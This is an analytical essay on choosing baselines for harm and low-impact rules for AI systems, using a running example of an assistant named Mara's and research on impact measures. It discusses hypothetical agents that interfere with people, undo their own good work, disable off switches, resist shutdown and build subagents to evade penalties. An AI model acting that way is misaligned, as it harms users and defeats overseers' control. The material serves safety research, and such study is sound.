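"Neutral" could also mean normal, or morally acceptable. Robert Nozick faced this choice in the essay *Coercion* (1969), which asks how threats differ from offers. Nozick answers that carrying out a threat would make someone worse off than they would be in the normal and expected course of events, while carrying out an offer would make them better off.

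Suppose a drug dealer who normally sells to an addict for $20 says one day that the addict can have the drugs only by beating somebody up. This is a threat, because the addict expected to buy them as usual. If a stranger makes the same proposal after the usual dealer's arrest, it is an offer. Similarly, if Mara's assistant normally writes her applications, it threatens her by saying it will write this one only if she lets it block her friend's calls. If it has never written one before, the same proposal is an offer.

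"Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the owner morally ought to do. Nozick thought it was a threat, and suggested that when the normal and morally required courses of events differ, the comparison should use whichever one the recipient prefers.

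That rule was meant for judging coercion. Used as a floor for an AI, it would always select the higher of the two baselines. If Mara's assistant normally does everything it can for her, her baseline score in the normal course of events is 90, which is also the best available. The ban would then become a duty to maximise just because she habitually relies on the assistant.

Using only the moral baseline has different problems. Immerman considers an account on which an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the agent done exactly what morality required. Suppose a dog attacks a toddler, and the parent can stop it only by throwing a rock at it. The parent has a duty to throw the rock, so the account implies that the rock doesn't harm the dog, which is plainly false. Applying this baseline to a ban on manipulation is also circular. An AI presumably has a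 duty not to manipulate Mara, so we would need to know what manipulation is before we could set the baseline, and judging by results was meant to avoid that question.

Nozick needed a baseline again in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he allows people to claim unowned things only if this doesn't leave others worse off. So the owner of the last waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever they like. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials may refuse to sell it, because the refusal doesn't deprive patients of anything they would otherwise have had. The researcher is in much the same position as Batman. Nozick acknowledged that fixing the baseline needed more investigation than he could give it in the book.

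### Limits on conduct and totals to minimise

In the same book, Nozick calls a limit on an agent's own conduct a *side constraint* and contrasts it with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise the total number of violations. Suppose a scam website is about to tell Mara two lies, and her assistant can keep her away from it only by telling her one itself. Under a utilitarianism of rights the assistant should tell the lie, which a side constraint against lying would forbid.

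Critics find side constraints paradoxical because they forbid committing one violation even to prevent two. Nozick replied that people are separate individuals with their own lives, so nobody may sacrifice one person for the sake of others. This reply works well when the victim and the beneficiaries are different people. It doesn't help with the scam website, because Mara is both the person the assistant lies to and the person it protects. A defence of the constraint in her case has to appeal to her authority over her own life. Nozick believed in such authority, and held that people may consent to acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Her consent therefore matters, but a floor on her attainable utility contains no information about whether she gave it.

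### Naming a default

Researchers who define harm mathematically have to specify what "otherwise" means. Richens and colleagues use a *default action*, which the person asking about harm must choose. In their version of the golf story, Alice doesn't give Bob any clubs. If she has no obligation to, the default is to give him nothing, and the harm she does him is 0. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has paid in advance, the default is to hand them over, and the harm is 1, the full value of the clubs to him.

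Their medical examples work the same way. Suppose a doctor leaves a patient untreated although guidelines require Treatment 1, the safer of the two treatments compared earlier. In a second case, a bystander with no duty of care leaves the same patient untreated. The doctor's default is Treatment 1. Three patients in ten would die untreated but survive with it, so the doctor's omission has an expected harm of 0.3. The bystander's default is no treatment, so the bystander's omission has an expected harm of 0. The harms differ only because the doctor had a duty to treat the patient and the bystander did not.

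Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and they think questions about harm are ambiguous unless a default is specified. Calculating the harm relative to every possible default and taking the largest figure would avoid the choice, but it amounts to comparing with the best possible action, which is one of the ways to end up with a duty to maximise. It would also count Treatment 1 as harmful, even though Treatment 1 never kills anyone, because in their model 16% of patients would die with Treatment 1 but survive with Treatment 2.

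*A Causal Analysis of Harm* sets a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Robin has no claim to golf clubs in the original story, so the default is his life without them. If he has caddied for Batman for years and received a new set every season, the default includes the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Failing to tip a waiter is a harm in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The paper gives no general rule for choosing the default either, and treats this flexibility as an advantage because people who disagree about harm can say exactly where they disagree.

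Default actions and default levels of well-being both have awkward cases. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare, severe reaction. If prescribing that drug is the default action, the harm is zero because the doctor did exactly that. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that "no treatment" is the natural one here. They also give an example against using a default level. Eve plans to rob Bob, but would be too frightened to do it if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who doesn't know about the plan, decides not to give Bob her club. For the robbery to count as a harm, the default has to be higher than Bob's well-being afterwards. But then Alice has harmed him too, because he is below the default and would have been better off with her club.

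The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. In another case from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and can argue that the car prevented something worse. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and insists that he would then have avoided both obstacles. If he is right, the car harmed him even in the paper's strictest sense. An AI developer can likewise make a system look harmless by leaving an option off the list.

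Philosophers disagree about how much this dependence on context should worry us. Alastair Norcross concluded that there is no basic fact about whether an act harms someone, only facts about how it compares with particular alternatives. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Norcross and argues that moral theorists can still classify some acts as harmful without qualification.

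Engineers can train a system once they have a default, even without a good argument for it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to good outcomes. It uses a reference treatment as the default, counts a patient as harmed if the chosen treatment turns out strictly worse than the reference would have, and subtracts a penalty proportional to how often this happens. In a small example with four patients and two stages of treatment, always operating gives the best total outcome, 30, but harms patients half the time. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

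They also tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. A system that ignored harm achieved an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With a moderate penalty for harm, the outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 0.081. The 0.081 figure depends on an assumption about how closely a patient's results on two treatments would match, which no data can settle because nobody can observe the same patient on both at once. Under other assumptions, the harm rate was as high as 0.113.

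A larger consequence of choosing a reference is that it exempts one way of acting from counting as harmful. Prescribing the reference treatment always has a harm rate of zero, even for a patient it suits badly, because no outcome is worse than itself. Li and colleagues also allow an existing policy to serve as the reference, and following that policy can then never count as harmful.

Mara's default could come from what she signed up for. If she pays for an assistant that answers questions, she is like the customer who paid for golf clubs in advance. Her floor for the grant is then 55, and the assistant harms her if it ignores her. It can meet this floor by answering alone, so a baseline above inaction doesn't have to lead to steering. If she had bought a service that guards her writing time, the floor might be 75 and the assistant would have to block the call, but she would have agreed to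 that. Neither contract covers what the assistant owes to people who never signed one, such as the friend trying to reach her.

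## What happens if "no interference" means keeping the world as it was?

Without a contract to set the floor, a developer could use Mara's situation when somebody switched the assistant on, which is called the *status quo baseline*. Her score for the grant was 60 before the phone rang, so the assistant must never leave her below 60. This sounds cautious because it seems to require only that the assistant leave things as it found them.

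Side-effect researchers write the state of the world at step t as s_t and the baseline state at that step as s′_t. With the status quo baseline,

**s′_t = s₀ for every t**

where s₀ is the state in which the agent started. In the ban, b for each goal is therefore what the person could attain from s₀, and it keeps that value however long the AI runs.

An agent with an impact penalty receives its task reward minus β × d(s_t, s₀), where d is the distance between the present state and the starting state, and β sets the weight of that distance. Suppose a person eats a meal that was on the table at the start. The meal can't come back, so d rises and the agent loses β times the rise, although it had nothing to do with the meal. The agent will score higher by stopping the person from eating if doing so reduces its task reward by less than this penalty.

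Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant to show this. A conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can take either of two equally short routes, one of which knocks the sushi off the belt. That route stops the customer from eating the sushi without making the agent's walk any longer, so even a tiny β can be reason enough to take it. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent knocked the sushi off the belt, which they call interference behaviour.

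Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) add in *Conservative Agency* that the starting-state baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explains in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that a baseline is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. The starting state can't do that because it contains no information about what would have changed anyway.

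### A duty to guard

If the rule protects only the grant, a floor of 60 forces Mara's assistant to block her friend's call or take over. If the rule also protects the friendship at its earlier level of 50, the assistant can't obey it, because every action leaves one goal below its floor.

| The assistant's action | Points below 60 on the grant | Points below 50 on the friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20 | 0 |
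| Answers questions | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the call | 0 | 40 |
| Takes over | 0 | 40 |
| Invents a deadline | 40 | 0 |

An instruction to keep the total shortfall as small as possible would work quite well here. Answering questions falls short by only 5 points, and blocking the call would do better only if one point on the grant counted for more than eight on the friendship. But this instruction is no longer a ban, and it still counts against the assistant the 5 points that Mara lost because of the phone call.

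When only the grant counts, the assistant has a duty to guard Mara's chances, but not yet a duty to maximise them. Maximising them would require it to take over, whereas blocking the call is enough to keep them above 60. If nothing threatens to push them below 60, the assistant can do nothing all evening.

Attainable utility will often fall below its starting level, because it is a forecast. Suppose that at the start of the evening the friend was as likely to phone as not, and that Mara could expect 40 on the grant with a call and 80 without one. Her starting score is the average, 60. On half of such evenings the friend would call and her score would drop below 60, though nobody had done anything wrong, and each time the assistant would have to step in. Even an accurate forecast falls when the news is bad, so a floor set at the original forecast obliges the AI to protect people from bad luck.

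People also give up chances on purpose. Turner and colleagues mention that someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly. If the floor protected the goal of getting to the airport fast, the AI would have to talk the hiker out of going.

A developer could instead keep updating the status quo, so that each comparison is with the moment before. The floor then rises with every gain, just as it would if it were set at Mara's highest score so far. Once she reaches 90, the assistant may do only what a duty to maximise would permit.

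In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner liked the idea of comparing with the current state, but thought it would give an agent strong reasons to avoid being shut down. The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting someone switch it off counts as a large change in what it can achieve. Mara's assistant would have a similar reason to resist shutdown if her score of 90 depended on its help and the rule counted later losses.

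### An early version, and what it left out

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, wanted planning programs to respect Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In one of their examples, a program told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

Their remedy was an instruction called *dont-disturb*. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if no step makes C false in any case where C was true at the start. If C is "Gore's files are private", the program may not expose a private file, but it needn't hide one that was already readable. A weaker instruction, *restore*, lets the program disturb things while it works if it puts them back afterwards. The user's command takes priority over *restore* but not over *dont-disturb*.

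Weld and Etzioni point out that any set of dont-disturb instructions is consistent, even one that protects both a statement and its opposite. They assumed the agent was the only cause of change, so it could always comply by doing nothing. Mara's floors of 60 and 50 conflict because her friend can also change things.

Dont-disturb covers only the first half of Asimov's law. For the "through inaction" half, Weld and Etzioni call an agent *vigilant* if it prevents a person from harming herself. Their primitive example is the message "Do you really want to delete all your files?" They suggest adding a name to each instruction. "Self" would restrict only the agent, "Sam" would make the agent clean up after Sam and try to prevent Sam's violations, and "everyone" would make it do the same for all other agents.

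They doubted this would work well. The agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it might tidy up while Sam is still working. They also expected users to find vigilance "extremely annoying". And an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. A status quo floor under Mara's attainable utility amounts to the "everyone" setting, because her score can fall no matter who causes the drop.

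### Clinginess

Turner, posting as TurnTrout, met the same problem in 2018 in *Worrying about the Vase*. The post proposed *whitelisting*, which penalises an agent whenever an object seems to turn into something else in a way that isn't on an approved list. A vase turning into shards isn't on the list, so the agent avoids breaking vases. But it also loses points when somebody else breaks one. Turner called an agent *clingy* if it stops other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects. Such an agent might find it easiest to put everything breakable into protected stasis before starting its task.

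Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, considered this the most damning problem with the proposal. A safeguard shouldn't make a well-behaved AI behave badly, and this one would give it a reason to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. In the discussion, Turner himself gave the example of an agent that cures people of cancer and then puts them in stasis, because otherwise they would go on to break things.

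Krakovna suggested exempting changes that would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner replied that people react to what the agent does, and the agent would still be penalised for their reactions. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* therefore tries to exempt those too. The agent compares a simulation in which it acts with one in which it does nothing, but people behave in both as if they had seen it act. Their reactions therefore appear in both simulations and don't add to the penalty.

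This removes the clinginess but, as already described, lets the agent get other people to do its damage. Turner asked how to distinguish, without making value judgements, between an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase and one that does something after which the person decides to break it. He offered no answer in the post and had become more pessimistic about finding a concise one.

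The same difficulty arises if the assistant tells Mara that her friend rang earlier, and she abandons the application to ring back. A ban on manipulation needs to distinguish an assistant that truthfully reports a call from one that invents it, but neither way of assigning blame does so. If the assistant is responsible for everything, it is to blame for the fall in her grant score even if her friend did ring, and if it isn't responsible for her reactions, it is blameless even if it made up the call.

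### What the status quo has in its favour

Few researchers now defend this baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, set it aside because they don't think that level of "stagnation" is desirable. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects it because it might penalise changes the agent didn't cause. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects often instead compares the agent's behaviour with taking no action.

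However, people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, which is a reason to leave those surroundings alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) expects side effects to be negative on average because they disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences, although it calls a simple penalty on distance from the starting state "very naive". *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) proposes that a robot should infer what people want from the state of their environment when it arrives. The robot then uses the starting state as evidence and remains free to improve on it. Krakovna and colleagues still expected this method to produce interference in places where other things change.

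The argument also works better for vases than for people's prospects, because somebody probably put the vase on its shelf deliberately, but nobody chose Mara's score of 60. If a fraudster has just emptied someone's bank account, a guarantee that they won't fall below their present level gives them very little protection.

A stronger argument for this baseline is that an AI can't satisfy it by letting harm happen. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an AI that takes over a moving car from a human driver. Comparing the AI with an inactive one would excuse a crash, as with the car on the winding road, but comparing the passengers with how they were at the handover would not. That seems the right standard for a driver, because whoever handed over the car also handed over responsibility for the people in it.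 It seems to fit Mara's case less well, because she hasn't asked anyone to guard her against her friends.

Another advantage of the status quo baseline is that a developer can record it on the first day, so the assistant can't lower it later by making Mara less capable. A photograph would be enough to record the condition of a vase, but recording Mara's attainable utility still requires a guess, because it is what she could expect *if* she pursued a given goal, which she may never do.

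The timing of the record also matters. The assistant must block the call if a floor on the grant was recorded a minute before the phone rang, but must not block it if floors on both goals were recorded, at 40 and 80, while the phone was ringing.

An old record can also leave the floor too low. Suppose Mara keeps the assistant for two years, becomes good at writing applications, and could now expect 85 without help. If the assistant then panics her with a false deadline and brings her down to 65, she is still above the original 60, so the rule permits the lie. Weld and Etzioni took a new starting state each time the user gave a command, which keeps the record recent. But with each new record, Mara's earlier losses stop counting, including any the assistant caused.

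## What happens if "no interference" means the AI doing nothing?

Under the status quo baseline, Mara's assistant has to make up for her friend's phone call. A baseline in which the assistant does nothing removes this requirement, because the friend would have phoned anyway. It sets the floors for Mara's chances at 40 for the grant and 80 for the friendship, and the assistant can meet both by leaving her alone.

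Researchers use two versions of the comparison. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be if the AI had done nothing since somebody switched it on. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing in place of its latest action only. With s′_t again standing for the baseline state at step t,

**Inaction: s′_t = s_t⁽⁰⁾**

**Stepwise inaction: s′_t = s_t⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾**

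The number in brackets is the step at which the imaginary AI goes idle. With (0) it never acts. With (t − 1) it copies the real AI until the last step, then skips that action. In the ban, b for each goal is what the person could attain from s′_t, so both versions give the same floor for the AI's first action but can differ after that.

Krakovna and colleagues define "doing nothing" as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Lindner and colleagues note that an idle agent can still influence its surroundings just by being present, so a world without the agent would be a different baseline.

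### Undoing good work

The inaction baseline was meant to stop agents from interfering with changes they didn't cause. In the sushi restaurant example, the customer eats the sushi if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by knocking it off the belt.

But this baseline creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the world departs from the baseline for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to break. Researchers call this *offsetting*, where an agent undoes the effects of its own actions, including the good ones, to return the world to the baseline.

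Suppose Mara's assistant gets a single reward of 20 for answering her questions, and a penalty every minute equal to the distance between her grant score and the baseline of 40. Answering raises her score to 55, so the penalty is 15 a minute, and after two minutes the total penalty of 30 exceeds the reward. The assistant can end the penalty by lowering her score back to 40, for example by deleting the notes she made from its answers.

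This happens because the penalty is two-sided and counts gains as well as losses. A score of 55 breaks no floor rule and would not be penalised under a one-sided penalty, which counts only shortfalls. So this kind of offsetting is mainly a problem for developers who turn the ban into a penalty on all change.

A one-sided penalty isn't completely safe, because a helpful action can make some other protected goal a little harder. In the vase example, Krakovna and colleagues found that some one-sided penalties that counted delays as losses still made the agent put the vase back, but those that counted only permanent losses did not. A ban that protected every goal Mara might have would run a similar risk.

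People want some offsetting. If the assistant has blocked the friend's call, Mara's friendship score is 10 against an inaction baseline of 80, so the assistant has to unblock it. Krakovna, posting as Vika, gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops. The agent should close the door behind it, or strangers could walk in.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a way to tell good offsetting from bad. An agent should undo things that were only a means to its task, such as opening the door, but leave the consequences of the finished task alone. Designers cause bad offsetting when they reward the task but forget to reward the consequences it was meant to achieve. In the vase example, they reward the agent for taking the vase off the belt, but not for the vase staying whole.

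Naiff and Goel point out that reversing something the agent did long ago can cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. Suppose the assistant declined a party invitation for Mara a month ago without asking her, and she has since bought a train ticket to visit her sister on the weekend of the party. Accepting the invitation now would give her two conflicting commitments rather than put her back where she would have been.

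### One step at a time

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to remove offsetting. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so an intact vase becomes the new baseline. The agent receives a penalty for each effect once, at the same step as it collects the reward, and can't cancel that penalty by breaking the vase.

In Mara's case, when the assistant answers her questions, the ban compares her score of 55 with 40. At the next step it compares her score with 55, because an idle assistant would leave the answers in place. Deleting them would put her 15 points below the floor. For the same reason, the ban forbids the assistant from writing the whole application and then deleting it, which the inaction baseline permits.

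The stepwise floor rises after good work, but it also falls when other people's actions lower Mara's chances. The assistant therefore doesn't have to guard every gain, which it had to do under the constantly updated status quo. If her friend calls back and an idle assistant would leave her chances at 45, the floor is 45, and the assistant can let the call through.

Turner and colleagues describe each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Under the starting-state baseline, people had already arranged things well when the agent arrived. Under the inaction baseline, they would have gone on to arrange things well without it. Under the stepwise baseline, they keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does, which seems the most realistic for someone who uses an assistant every day.

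### The filter that affects nobody until noon

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the assistant installs a call filter at eight in the morning, and the friend phones at noon. At one minute past eight, the filter hasn't affected anybody. By noon, it is already in place and would block the call even if the assistant did nothing, so the baseline includes the blocked call.

Krakovna, posting as Vika, makes the same point with an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase reaches the ground, the result of doing nothing is a broken vase.

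Isaac Asimov used this loophole in the story "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Some robots in the story have a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm people but not to let people come to harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, because it knows it is fast enough to catch the weight. It could then decide not to catch it and let gravity do the harm, without ever taking an action that its law forbids.

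The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what would happen if the AI did nothing from some point onwards. The AI runs two rollouts, one starting just after its action and one starting from the baseline, and compares them. The table shows the results for Mara's friendship score.

| When and how the rule checks | Score with the filter | Baseline score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, at eight, looking one minute ahead | 80 | 80 | 0 |
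| Stepwise, at noon | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stepwise, at eight, with rollouts to noon | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Inaction, at noon | 10 | 80 | 70 |

Attainable utility is already a forecast, but it includes the missed call without any rollouts only if it is based on the right assumption about what the AI will do next. Turner and colleagues give an example where the assumption is wrong. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Their penalty depends on how well the agent could do at various goals, one of which is staying on. With a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, disabling the switch at the first step gives this goal a value of 1/(1 − γ). Waiting gives it γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. If γ is 0.996, the values are 250 and 249, so disabling the switch adds only 1 point to the penalty. It would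 add about 250 if the comparison were with the agent continuing to do nothing and being shut down.

The 80 in the first row of the table has the same flaw. It is based on the assumption that the filter will be gone by noon, though nobody plans to remove it.

### What rollouts cost

To run a rollout, an AI has to predict what would happen if it did nothing, which here means predicting what Mara and her friend would do. An assistant that doesn't foresee the call incurs no penalty for blocking it.

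Somebody also has to decide how far ahead to look. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment and miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues add up the whole future instead, using

**rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)**

where V_k is the value of the state after k idle steps. This has no cut-off, but gives distant harm very little weight. With a γ of 0.99 and one step a minute, a loss of 70 points that starts four hours later and never ends counts as a loss of about 6. Their shortcut for calculating the sum also assumes that the same action always has the same result, which is not how phone calls to upset friends tend to go.

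Assuming that the AI will stop after one action causes another problem. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump but, in the rollout, cannot prepare for its landing. Mara's assistant would have the same problem with any job that takes more than one step. If it starts to reorganise her draft, then in the rollout it stops and leaves the paragraphs scattered across the document.

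Lindner and colleagues therefore suggest that the rollout could follow the agent's current policy instead. This would let the assistant finish reorganising the draft, but it seems to bring back Asimov's loophole. When the robot drops the weight, it plans to catch it, so the rollout predicts no harm. If the robot then changes its plan, letting the weight fall becomes the default and carries no penalty. The first rollout would predict the harm only if it also predicted the change of plan. Assuming that the robot will do nothing is safer because it doesn't rely on the robot's intentions.

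Some environments are also so sensitive that small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that any action there leads to a world quite different from the baseline, so a penalty on distance either stops the agent from acting at all or is too weak to prevent real damage. Drawing on earlier work, they favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing one particular future with another. A floor on attainable utility already has some of this advantage because it is an average. For example, a reply to Mara's question may change every later minute of her evening without making her any less likely to finish the application.

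### The red light

Even perfect rollouts leave a problem, which Krakovna (as Vika) explains in the post. An agent has to drive a car along a straight road from A to B. After it accelerates once, the car keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. Further along is a red light with a pedestrian crossing.

When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, so the agent receives a penalty whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, running the red light is the default and adds no penalty, while braking would probably add one because it departs from the default. The stepwise baseline therefore gives the agent no reason to stop, but the inaction baseline does, because the pedestrian would have crossed safely if the agent had never moved off.

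Mara's filter works the same way. The assistant loses 70 points at eight o'clock, when it installs the filter. Suppose it could remove the filter at eleven, in time for the call. With a one-sided penalty, removing it recovers none of those points, so the assistant has no reason to remove it. With a two-sided penalty, removing it loses another 70, because it raises the friendship score from a default of 10 to 80. The assistant would then lose 140 points in total if it removed the filter before the call, but only 70 if it let the filter block the call.

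Krakovna concludes that penalising delayed effects trades off against avoiding offsetting. An agent that has started a process that will cause harm can prevent the harm only by undoing what it did, and the stepwise baseline removes its reason to do so. Using the starting state as the baseline would avoid this trade-off but bring back the problem of interference.

In the discussion, Stuart Armstrong took the example as evidence that an agent needs to know which effects matter to people, since killing a pedestrian is terrible but startling a pigeon off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the example is about the baseline, which should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect. In her view, the measure of distance should determine how bad each effect is.

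### Krakovna's proposal and three objections

Krakovna proposes going back to the inaction baseline, accepting that it encourages offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the effects that people want. The designer rewards the agent for every step at which the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. The agent would then lose reward by breaking the vase. She thinks it is reasonable to rely on the reward for this, because designers find it easier to say what an agent should do than to list everything it shouldn't.

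If designers can't write such a reward, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. Once Mara's assistant had answered her questions, it would be compared with an assistant that does nothing from then on, so the floor would be 55 and deleting her notes would break the rule. Between rewards, the assistant would still have to repair any damage it caused. The designer would need rollouts at each restart, because otherwise the assistant could install a filter just before a restart and the filter would never count against it.

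Naiff and Goel describe a similar compromise, in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed period and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. This gives the agent a reason to close doors it has just opened, but not to reverse things it did years ago. The comparison still misses effects that appear after the period ends.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections to rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete.

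- The finished state can have bad side effects of its own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may be large enough to make the agent ignore them. When Mara's assistant takes over, it moves her grant score by 50 points and her friendship score by 70. If the application stays finished only while the phone is silent, a reward above 120 protects the application but also pays for silencing her friend.
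- Many tasks have no finished state. An assistant that manages a calendar earns its reward bit by bit, and at no point is the calendar done.
- The agent keeps earning after it has done its job, so it has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

The last objection seems the most serious, because designers would be replacing a fault that ruins vases with one that makes the agent harder to control. But this objection applies only to an agent that receives rewards. A floor rule gives the assistant no reward, and so no reason to stay switched on.

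Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem and call for a new baseline. For tasks with a clear goal, they suggest drawing a diagram of what causes what. The agent must leave alone whatever the finished task causes, and may undo everything else. In Mara's case, the finished application leads to a submission and perhaps a grant, which the assistant must not undo. The blocked call helped get the application finished but did not result from it, so the assistant may unblock the phone. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend this to tasks without a clear goal.

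### What happens by default and what should happen

A commenter on Vika's post asked whether an impact measure should also evaluate its baseline. The default outcome is sometimes what should happen, but it can also be a pedestrian's death. Doing nothing also feels different when it lets someone die than when it lets them live.

Krakovna replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input about the particular situation, and impact measures are meant to work without that input. She argued that if someone dies while an AI sits in its box, the death isn't part of the AI's impact on the world.

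This is a good answer for a measure of impact, but it is less helpful to Mara, who wants to know why an assistant that ignores her questions has done her no harm. On Krakovna's account, the floor of 40 measures what the assistant caused and doesn't imply that ignoring her is acceptable. A developer who thinks ignoring her is unacceptable needs another rule, such as the duty to answer questions that Immerman's account of harm suggests.

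The reply also depends on "doing nothing" being at least harmless, which it isn't for the car on the winding road. This is especially a problem for the stepwise baseline, because at every moment of the journey it compares what the AI does with letting go of the wheel. The inaction baseline has the problem only if the car was already moving when the AI took over.

One remedy is to replace "nothing" with behaviour that experts know to be safe. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a baseline takes a lot of time and isn't always possible. In the discussion of the post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy and comparing the agent with that. Both remedies depend on a view of how the AI ought to behave. For driving, hardly anyone would object to "stay in lane". But if the standard for Mara's assistant is a simpler assistant that answers questions, her floor rises to 55, and the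 assistant breaks the rule by staying silent.

Even for a desk assistant, "doing nothing" can mean several things. Suppose Mara's assistant silences her phone every night at ten. Doing nothing could mean silencing it as usual or letting it ring. If silence is the default, a friend who calls at half past ten counts as having lost nothing. A company accused of harming its users would want to choose whichever meaning suited it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which puts a price on the side effects of AI agents' actions, guards against this by writing the default for each situation into a contract. This prevents the operator from seeing the price first and then choosing the default that makes it smallest.

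### Agents that limit themselves

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong found that these penalties have a stranger problem, which is that they can make an agent time-inconsistent. Such an agent would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later, so its surroundings can extract reward from it and give it nothing in return.

In the post's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. It is penalised for changing how well it could achieve another goal, reaching a red button, so every step towards or away from the red button adds to the penalty. The direct route to the blue button takes eight moves but passes within three squares of the red one. A detour of forty-six moves stays at least seven squares away, which lowers the penalty but delays the reward.

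Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for some number of turns, with no downside except the penalty. It incurs the penalty once, because it can no longer reach the red button quickly. It then walks straight to the blue button without further penalty, since getting closer to the red one no longer changes what it could do. It scores better this way than on either route. The robot gives up an option it would not have used, because the penalty depends on whether it has that option. Armstrong argues that the inaction baseline and the starting state have the same flaw.

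One commenter agreed but thought the behaviour might sometimes be welcome. An agent might limit itself by gaining power in one narrow way instead of in general.

The flaw comes from measuring what the agent itself could do. A ban that protects Mara avoids some of this trouble because it measures what she could do, but that includes getting help from the assistant. Suppose a two-sided penalty counts help that she could get by asking. Each time the assistant opens a document or loads a template, it changes how much it could help her and is penalised. It might incur a smaller total penalty by deleting its writing tools on the first day, because it would be penalised once and then be useless to her from then on.

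An agent can also avoid a penalty by building a second agent, called a *subagent*. Naiff and Goel review this problem for measures based on the agent's own abilities. A subagent doesn't help the agent avoid a penalty for losing abilities, but it can help the agent avoid a penalty for gaining them, because the agent can stay weak while the subagent becomes powerful. This works only if the penalty for building the subagent is small and the subagent acts independently, since otherwise its actions count as the agent's own.

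A ban that measures Mara's chances is harder to evade in this way, because a blocked call lowers her score whichever program blocks it. But the choice of baseline still matters. Suppose the assistant launches a helper program that starts blocking calls an hour later. Under the inaction baseline, the helper wouldn't exist, so the missed calls count as a loss. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the launch isn't penalised because no calls have been blocked yet, and the later blocking isn't penalised because the helper would block calls even if the assistant then did nothing. A rollout at the time of the launch would reveal the loss if the assistant can predict what its helper will do, which may be difficult if the helper is as clever as the assistant.

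### Does either baseline create a duty to act?

Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing never violates a floor. When the assistant does nothing, Mara's actual situation is the same as the baseline, so V equals b for every goal. Turner and colleagues wanted this result and made sure that an agent gets no penalty for doing nothing. The floors also can't conflict, as those of 60 and 50 did under the status quo baseline, because doing nothing meets all of them at once.

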